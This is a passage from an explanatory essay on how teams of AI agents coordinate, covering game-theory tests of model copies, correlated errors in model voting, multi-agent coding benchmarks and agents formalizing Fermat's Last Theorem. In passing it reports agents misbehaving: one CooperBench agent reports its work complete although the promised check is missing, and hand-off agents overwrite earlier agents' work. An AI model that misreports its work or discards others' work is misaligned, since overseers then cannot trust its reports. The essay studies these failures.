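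Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how team reasoning starts. Bacharach sees thinking of a group as "us" as a psychological process, which the chance of a joint gain encourages and the temptation to double-cross a partner discourages. Sugden thinks a person can decide to adopt team reasoning, but that it leads to action only with some assurance that the others have adopted it too. Neither believes a person can first use self-interest to decide whether to reason as an individual or as a team member, because the person's goals depend on which they do. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that people can see that a group would achieve results they prefer and can join it for that reason. Gold notes that this seems to give the individual's goals priority, which a theory with several levels of agency would have to justify.

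Copies of one model should get Sugden's assurance more easily than strangers do, because if one copy reasons as a team member, another with the same prompt probably does too. But a copy can't always use team reasoning to work out its own part in the best plan. In Hi-Lo it can, since both parts are the same. If two robots must leave a room through different doors, however, there are two equally good plans, and neither robot can tell which door is its own.

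### Thirteen models play against themselves

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of a model coordinate without communicating in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told each agent that the others were running the same model, showed it the payoffs, and asked it to maximize its own reward. Agents played a single round, so they couldn't learn from experience. The researchers rotated the action labels, because copies that always pick the first option on a list would otherwise seem to coordinate.

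They compared the results with Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If a is the average joint payoff, N the payoff in the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, and O and W the best and worst possible joint payoffs, then the score is

s = (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and s = (a − N)/(N − W) otherwise.

A score of 1 is the best possible result, 0 matches the equilibrium, and −1 is the worst. In games with several equilibria, the comparison is lenient because it uses the worst one. In the file format game, that is the equilibrium where each agent switches with probability 2/7, for an average payoff of 20/7, or about 2.9. Two agents that both keep the old format get 4 each, so they score 0.16 even though they missed the better format.

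The table shows the two-player results for GPT-5.6 Luna and for eleven small open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

| Game | What the players face | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Both gain by choosing the same action | 0.86 to 1.00 | the best come close to Luna |
| Stag hunt | Joint action pays most but is risky alone | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for the best two |
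| Public goods | Both gain from contributions, which cost the giver | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for the same two |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting is tempting, but both gain by cooperating | 0.47 to 0.60 | mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different actions | 0.47 to 0.60 | mixed, with one at −0.88 |
| Chicken | Each wants to hold firm, but it is worst if both do | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, most near 0 |
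| Anti-coordination | Both gain by choosing different actions | 0.86 to 1.00 | several below −0.5 |

The other large model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got the best possible result in five of the seven games. Among the small models, size didn't predict success, and the kind of game mattered more. Several models that did well when they had to match did very badly when they had to differ. If agents earn 1 for choosing different actions and 0 for choosing the same one, a score of −0.5 in a two-action game means that they chose the same action three times out of four, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins.

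Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to the agents' similarity. Two copies that reason identically choose the same obvious option, or focal point, which helps when they must match and hurts when they must differ. This explanation fits the small models, but GPT-5.6 Luna did very well when its copies had to differ. In the two-action game, agents that randomize in the same way choose different actions at most half of the time, which gives a score of 0, so something must have distinguished the copies of Luna. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying them as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts mentioned those roles, the large models may have used them, for instance by giving the first action to Player 1.

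Groups of four to six agents did worse. In these games, two teams of interchangeable agents chose from two or three actions. With two actions, eight of the eleven small models scored below 0 even in the coordination game. With three, almost every model scored below 0 in almost every game. The best results were 0.24 and 0.21, in a game where each team needed a certain number of members to take the same action. Sinishaw and colleagues left out both large models to save money, so we don't know whether better models would also fail in groups.

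### Why copies cooperate

In every condition, the agents knew that they faced a copy, so the good scores could come from self-prediction, as Hofstadter would hope, or from habits the models would show towards anyone.

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games against copies, other models and fixed strategies. All models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed between generations, falling from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. If a company runs a whole team of agents on one model, updating that model could therefore change how every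 agent treats the others.

In older models, cooperation could depend on what the options were called. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four models from 2024 play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models cooperated in every round when they had to answer immediately, but not when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", although the payoffs were the same. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they moved towards defection, and Llama-3-70B defected almost every time. So their cooperation didn't come from working out that a copy would do the same, and more reasoning led them away from Hofstadter's conclusion.

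Some newer models stop cooperating in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A superrational agent facing a copy would cooperate in the last round for the same reason as in the first.

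Anthropic observed copies of one model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. The copies settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this game. If Anthropic's report is representative, Hofstadter was right that similar reasoners choose alike, but they don't necessarily choose the better option.

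### Identical agents, different roles

Copies also choose alike when they shouldn't. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game together, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code. In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by following light rays, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have discussed who would build what, but agents with similar projects ran into similar problems. The same tendency can flood a shared job queue or keep competitors' prices identical.

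Getting identical agents to do different things is known as symmetry breaking. Suppose n agents must fill n different roles, and each picks role j with the same probability pⱼ, independently of the others. There are n! ways to assign the agents to the roles, and each has probability p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, so the team succeeds with probability

n! · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ ≤ n!/nⁿ.

The product is largest when all the probabilities equal 1/n, which limits the chance of filling every role to 50% for two agents, 22% for three, 9.4% for four and 0.04% for ten. A shared preference lowers the chance further. Two agents that each choose the first role 90% of the time fill both roles only 18% of the time. Greater intelligence doesn't raise the limit as long as all the agents see the same thing and have to choose at the same time.

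Agents do much better if they can see the result and try again. Suppose an agent that is alone in a role keeps it, and the others choose at random among the free roles. Two agents then need two attempts on average, and four agents need about three. But at least some of the choices must actually be random, because agents that all respond to a clash with the same sensible-looking second choice will clash again, as the agents on LoopBench's rings did when they all switched from red to blue.

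Without random choices, repetition and messages don't help in a perfectly symmetric network. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical agents without names or numbers can't always elect a leader. If all the agents in a ring start in the same state and follow the same instructions, then in every round they send the same messages, receive the same messages and move to the same new state. So whenever one agent declares itself the leader, all the others do too. Cole and Vishkin's fast coloring method avoids this problem because its agents start with different numbers.

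Giving each agent a number is also the simplest remedy here. Agents with the same weights and the same instruction, "take the role with your number", will then fill every role without exchanging a message. The software that starts the agents can assign the numbers. A shared list that rejects names already in use works too, because the first agent to register a name keeps it and the others must choose another.

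A puzzle in Hofstadter's column shows how awkward the problem is for superrational players. Twenty people each receive a letter offering a billion dollars, but the offer is valid only if exactly one of them answers. If their shared reasoning leads them all to answer or all to stay silent, nobody gets the money. The best common rule is for each to answer with a probability of 1/20, which produces exactly one answer only 38% of the time. If the letters were numbered, the players could expect number 1 to answer.

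### Why training can get stuck

When developers train one model to play every position in a team, symmetry can also keep the team from finding a better plan. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2022) illustrates this with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they take different trips and 1 if they take the same trip. If both must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average.

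If a developer lets one taxi change its strategy while the other keeps tossing a coin, nothing improves, because the two taxis still take different trips half of the time, whatever the first one does. Varaiya would call the coin toss person-by-person satisfactory, but it isn't optimal.

Emmons and colleagues proved that in every game where all players receive the same payoff, if no small change to the common strategy improves the result, then no single agent can improve it by changing its own strategy, however large the change. To see why, suppose one agent could help the team by switching to some action, and that every interchangeable agent instead shifts a tiny probability ε towards that action. The chance that exactly one agent switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs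 any harm from several agents switching at once. The small common change would therefore improve the result, which contradicts the assumption.

So if training a shared strategy has reached a point of this kind, any further improvement requires changing at least two copies. In the taxi example, one could drive to work with probability 1/2 + ε and the other with probability 1/2 − ε. Their average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 2ε², and it reaches 2 if the probabilities keep diverging until they reach 1 and 0. A second theorem shows that, except in certain special cases with ties, a small joint change can improve the best shared strategy exactly when that strategy involves randomizing. Emmons and colleagues found that it did in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, depending on the number of players and actions.

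Trying to break the symmetry isn't always worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If the robots try for the higher reward by randomizing with the same probabilities, they succeed at most 39% of the time, so they do better by all choosing a.

Sharing a model is harmless when the agents can see that they are in different situations. In Long and colleagues' trained supply chain, for example, the four copies responded to different stock and orders. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, agents with a common strategy can still behave differently, because a strategy specifies an action for each situation an agent might be in.

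### Copies make the same mistakes

Similarity also limits what a team gains from having its members check each other. If many agents judge a question independently and each is right more often than not, a majority vote is almost always right. Correlated errors, mistakes that several agents make together, weaken this effect. Suppose n votes each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r. Their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

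m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

so n correlated votes are worth about m independent ones.

| Correlation | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 agents to 100 adds less than a third of a vote. The upper limit is 1/r.

Current models have correlations of about this size, even when different companies made them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given.

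| Test set | Mean correlation of errors | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. But people's answers were less alike than the models', with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by a similar measure.

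Models can give the same wrong answer as well as fail at the same time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So better models may make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching each other's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among fifteen models, those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4%.

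Mixing models from different families is a popular remedy, but it seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and ρ is the correlation of their errors, both accept a share of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

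Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families, the share is 9.8%. At 0.26, their average across families, it is 8.2%. Using two models that each accept only 15% of false claims would help more than pairing models from different families, lowering the share to 6.8% even at the higher correlation. In the measured data, taken from the internal activations of fifteen open-weight models, same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

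All these figures compare different models. Copies of one model with the same context are probably even more alike, which would fit Long and colleagues' finding that taking 100 samples per order made their supply chains no steadier than taking one. Giving copies different evidence should make their errors less similar. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own agents did, because they will have different histories and won't all be the same model.

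The formula for effective votes is also limited because it uses only the correlations between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that these correlations can't reveal how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong half of the time, with no correlation between any two, they might never all be wrong at once, or they might all be wrong a quarter of the time. This matters for a team that can recognize a right answer when one member finds it, because such a team fails only when every member does. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models tested failed together 5.2% of the time. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right.

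A team can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error that a vote between them would not reveal. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It can't expose the rest, because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

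## Teams of agents writing software together

A team that writes software can check its work by running the program instead of voting on whether the work is right. Programmers write tests, which are small programs that call a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer. Tests can also expose local-perspective failures, such as two changes that each pass their own tests but break the program when combined.

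Suppose one agent writes a function that looks up a customer's orders and returns them as a list. Another agent writes the page that displays the orders, but it expects a dictionary, in which every order has a label. The second agent tests its page with made-up orders in that format. Both agents' tests pass, but the page crashes when it calls the real function. Git, the standard software for combining changes, reports no conflict because it compares lines of text and the agents edited different lines. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a mismatch between a list and a dictionary as its example of this problem.

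Git reports a merge conflict when two agents change the same lines. For example, if one developer wants names sorted regardless of capital letters and another wants them in descending order, both agents may rewrite the same sorting command. Picking either version drops the other request, although a single command could satisfy both. This conflict is at least visible, but *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when one agent renames a data field and another keeps using the old name, each agent's work looks correct until somebody combines the two.

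### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task is to add two small features to the same library. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so all the tasks are solvable, but in 77% of them the two features' separate reference solutions conflict.

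In the paired setting, each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code. It couldn't see its partner's edits, but the two could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent received both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
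| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Dividing the work doesn't have to hurt performance this much. A later version of the paper by Khatua and colleagues reports that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while pairs of agents solved three out of ten. Weak programming doesn't fully explain the agents' failures, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

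In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent meant an extra feature to build, some of this decline would happen even without coordination problems. For example, if each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, all of them would succeed in 69% of cases with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured rates fell faster than this, so agents in larger groups probably interfered with each other more.

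Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by hand and sorted them by cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent hears what its partner is doing but works as if it hadn't. In one task, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, then made its own changes as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that its work was complete, but the merged code had no such check.
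- **Communication (26%).** Agents fail to exchange what they need. One agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

The ranking of the three causes is uncertain because it rests on only 50 cases. The first two both involve claims that the receiver can't check. A report such as "I added the handler at line 50" describes a copy of the code that only the sender can see, so the receiver has to trust it or ignore it. Khatua and colleagues suspect that models do badly here because they learned in training to distrust claims they can't verify. They suggest that agents paste the actual code into their messages so that the partner has something to check.

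In an older classification, a smaller share of failures came from interactions between agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) and found 14 types of failure. About 44% of failures came from the design of the system, for example when agents repeated steps or didn't know when to stop, 32% from misunderstandings between agents, and 24% from poor checking of results. These shares are for models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. Some of the types also depend on how the frameworks worked. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations require a shared process, and don't arise when each agent has its own context.

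### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks with messages switched off. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but didn't significantly raise any model's final success rate. This is partly because of how the researchers merged the code. They first tried Git's ordinary merge. If the result failed, they tried keeping both agents' lines wherever the two conflicted, and then tried a small model they had trained to clean up trivial conflicts. The table gives GPT-5's success rate after each step.

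| Merging method | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| Also keeping both agents' lines | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Also using the small model | 27.9% | 27.9% |

If two agents each add a line at the same place in a file, Git reports a conflict, but keeping both lines often solves it. Agents that could talk to each other avoided such conflicts by claiming separate lines, but their advantage disappeared once the merging software ran, because it could repair most of these conflicts anyway.

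The remaining failures had more to do with the code's behavior than its location. In one task, an agent changed an editing function to accept several files and told its partner. But the partner kept building on the older version in its own copy of the code, where the function took a single file name. After the merge, the program looked for one file whose name was the entire list.

The prompt probably contributed to this result. It told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and claim exact line ranges, but it didn't ask them to agree on names or data formats. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to confusion between where to edit and what to edit. The researchers expect the remedy to come from training models to coordinate, not from better prompts.

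### Ways to close the gap

Mediratta and colleagues looked more closely at what agents need to know about each other. In their tests, the two requests came from different developers, and by default neither agent knew the other existed. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Requests that change the same code | Halves that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
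| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents that know about each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages and know both requests | 56% | 83% |
| A second agent that starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% |

Letting the agents talk helped little, but showing each agent the other's request closed most of the gap. Each agent could have shared this information by copying its request into one message. The prompt that showed agents both requests also told them to solve both problems together, so better instructions may explain part of the gain. On requests that change the same code, this arrangement also cost 2.7 times as much as using one agent.

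Pairs of agents still failed often when each agent could run the final tests for its own request. They succeeded on 38% of the tasks whose two requests change the same code, compared with 98% for a single agent that had both sets of tests. In 58% of the failures on such tasks across the parallel arrangements, each half passed its own tests, but no method of merging the halves produced a program that passed both sets.

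Having one agent finish its code before handing it to a second cost about as much as having both work in parallel, and it succeeded far more often. The second agent doesn't need a message about a function's output format if it can read the function. But the agents have to work one after another, so the last of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others. A merge queue, in which only finished changes wait, shortens the delay but can itself become a scarce resource.

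Giving the second agent more information about the first agent's work could also do harm. When the second agent could see the history of edits, it overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% when it saw only the current code. Agents with the history often checked the earlier edits against their own request, judged them to be incorrect attempts at it, and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same code as existing behavior and extended it.

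A pair can also work in parallel if one member combines the results. CooperBench (2026), a later report from the benchmark's team, tested GPT-5.5. A single agent solved 56% of the tasks, and two equal partners who could fetch each other's changes through Git solved 51%. A pair with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad solved 61%. The equal partners trailed the single agent by 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5, but the model, the agent software and the access to Git had all changed.

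On a sample of about 50 tasks, the lead's team solved 31 with both the shared task list and the shared scratchpad, 20 without the task list and 15 without the scratchpad. The lead worked for about two minutes after its partner had finished, combining the code and rerunning the tests, so the team took slightly longer than a single agent. Neither of the equal partners had this role. In 32% of tasks they submitted identical code, because they had fetched each other's changes and ended up with only one of the two features.

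Teams can also improve without a lead. *Relic* (2026) tested a system for organizing Claude Opus 4.6 agents as equals on 47 of the tasks. A single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair 13 and a pair using the system 28. The pair using the system did only negligibly better than the single agent, but its improvement over the ordinary pair suggests that much of the loss comes from how two agents work together, and that developers can reduce it without retraining the model.

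### Up to eighty agents build a game

Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts for organizing the groups. It told some groups to form teams, and told others which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In the rest, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

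The models differed in how they shared the work. Anthropic measured how many pull requests, or proposed changes, were merged into the main version of the game, and how much agents worked on the same files. An agent's "code sharing" score is the average proportion of its files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much of each file the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has a score of 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18.

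Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both groups left most of them open. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and shared a fair amount of code.

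Keeping to one's own files is a sensible way to avoid merge conflicts, and pairs in CooperBench that clearly divided files or line ranges also tended to succeed. But the files still have to work together, and one agent's file can pass a list to another agent's file that expects a dictionary. The share of changes merged doesn't measure whether the files work together. A group could merge everything and still produce a bad game, as the newer models did.

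A lead agent helped in CooperBench, but a chief executive made little difference. One possible reason is that the lead had to combine the code and run the tests, whereas the chief executive's job, as Anthropic describes it, was to hand out assignments. The lead also had only one partner and a precise specification.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

The same Anthropic study included a task whose parts hardly depend on each other. A group of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each searching a section of code that Anthropic had assigned to it.

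With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. These totals aren't a fair measure of the benefit of teamwork, because the group used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The independent agents also had to stay within the core code, and about half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The clearer benefit of teamwork is that the group could choose where to look and let its members specialize. The group still missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the two methods complement each other.

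Agents can easily search for flaws in parallel because one agent's failure to find a flaw doesn't spoil another's success, but in the game, a change to one part could break several others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks. The teams were made up of agents that worked separately, agents with a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, or agents with both a coordinator and direct messages. The study used nine models from 2025 and tested 260 combinations. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent. The table gives the highest and lowest changes reported for a team, relative to the single agent's success rate.

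| Task | One agent | Highest change | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. A coordinator could then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks consist of a few steps that have to happen in order. Teams still had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the item, although a single agent could do the first two almost instantly. The budget was fixed, so every message also left less of it for working on the task.

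Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is only a rough guide, because a single agent succeeds well above that rate on the workplace tasks, yet one kind of team still did slightly better. The software result is also less certain than it looks in the table, because each combination was tested on 20 tasks, so each success rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

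In Kim and colleagues' study, teams failed on about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times, but these figures are a less direct measure. They estimate, from the agents' transcripts, the extra work that coordination failures cause.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

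A developer can sometimes reorganize a task so that its parts become independent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project from February 2026 in which 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors. The agents wrote about 70,000 tokens per session, roughly 15 times the average budget for a whole team in Kim and colleagues' tests.

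The agents had no coordinator and could not message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to pick another task. The folder broke the symmetry between the agents. It is a much simpler record than the shared task graph that agents later used to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

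Tests gave the agents a common view of the project. Each session started with an empty context, so an agent had to learn the state of the work from progress notes and test results. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to work on. The tests also defined the goal, and Carlini spent most of his effort on them because agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. He kept the test output short so it wouldn't fill the agents' contexts. To save time, each agent could also run a fixed random sample of the tests. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered the whole suite.

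The method stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. The kernel acted as a single huge test that either passed or failed. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Having more agents didn't help because they all had the same next step.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler he could trust, to split the one large task into many smaller ones. For each trial, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel failed, the bug had to involve those remaining files, and an agent could narrow it down by having GCC compile more of them. Suppose ten files trigger separate bugs and each agent tests a random tenth of all files. Each agent will then run into one bug on average, and different agents will mostly run into different bugs.

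Some bugs remained because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, as two agents' changes can. Random samples rarely catch these bugs. If each sample contains a tenth of the files, it includes both members of a given pair only about 1% of the time. Carlini needed an additional method to find such pairs.

The project didn't compare the team with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the team added beyond speed. This way of working reached its limits towards the end, when new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. Carlini added a system that ran the tests on every change and enforced the results more strictly, but he still couldn't get the agents to fix several weaknesses. The compiler produced inefficient code, and it relied on GCC for a small part of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and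 Linux allows only 32. Agents can learn from tests that a change broke something elsewhere, but they still have to find a change that works everywhere.

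## Agents formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, whereas tests check only a sample of what a program does. In August 2026, dozens of agents used the proof assistant Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work.

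### What it means to formalize a proof

To formalize a proof is to rewrite it in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, a proof that for every natural number x, if x < 2, then x + 3 < 5. The one-line proof applies a fact from Lean's library, that adding the same number to both sides preserves an inequality. Lean confirms that this fact yields exactly the statement. If the statement ended in "x + 3 < 4", Lean would reject the proof.

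Mathematicians skip obvious steps in their proofs and cite published results, but in Lean someone has to write out every step, down to the axioms or to a theorem already in the library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has about two million lines, but it lacked much of the theory behind Wiles's proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a community project to formalize the theorem. The project has funding until 2029, and in its current phase contributors assume some deep results from the 1980s without proof.

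Two features of Lean matter when agents divide the work. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so one agent can use a statement that another hasn't proved yet. Lean also checks only whether a proof establishes its statement, not whether the statement means what its author intended.

### Losing track of the project

The agents' first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, which ran the project, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

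An earlier project shows in more detail how this can happen. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, had Claude Opus 4.5 formalize a 500-page textbook on combinatorics. It took a week, 30,000 agent runs and roughly $100,000. The agents formalized all 340 target theorems and definitions. The project had reviewers, a merge queue and a list of open issues, but the software didn't use the dependencies between tasks to decide what agents should work on.

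Agents working on three chapters each wrote their own definition of the same concept. The repair began with a fourth, shared definition. One chapter never switched to it, because 8,000 lines of code relied on the chapter's own version.

Agents also wrote two definitions of a harder concept, a rule for rearranging the entries of a table, and both were wrong. An agent assigned a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) proved it if it happened to hold for the wrong definition, and left a counterexample and a comment if it was false. Each agent did what its task required, but none traced the problem back to the definition and fixed it.

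Almost 4,700 runs ended because the agent's task had to wait for another task, and the software simply put such tasks back in the queue. Requiring agents to document what was blocking them didn't solve the problem. The agents became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", who wrote up why a distant issue prevented them from working. The researchers recommend keeping a graph of dependencies and using it to decide which agents to start.

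### A shared graph of theorems

Anthropic's agents succeeded after they moved to a platform built around such a graph. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, designed the platform with collaborators at Columbia. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Agents post theorem statements on the platform, and nobody can edit them afterward. Proofs are separate files, and the platform accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the posted statement. A proof may rely on other posted statements, including unproved ones. If it relies on unproved statements, it is conditional on their being true, and Chen and colleagues call it a proof-sketch.

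The statements and their links form a directed acyclic graph. Each link points from a statement to one it relies on (directed), and following the links never leads back to the start (acyclic). If the graph had cycles, two agents could each "prove" their statement by assuming the other's.

Suppose agents are trying to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. They have already posted the statements below, and those named Goal, Even and Three have proof-sketches.

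| Name | Statement | Relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
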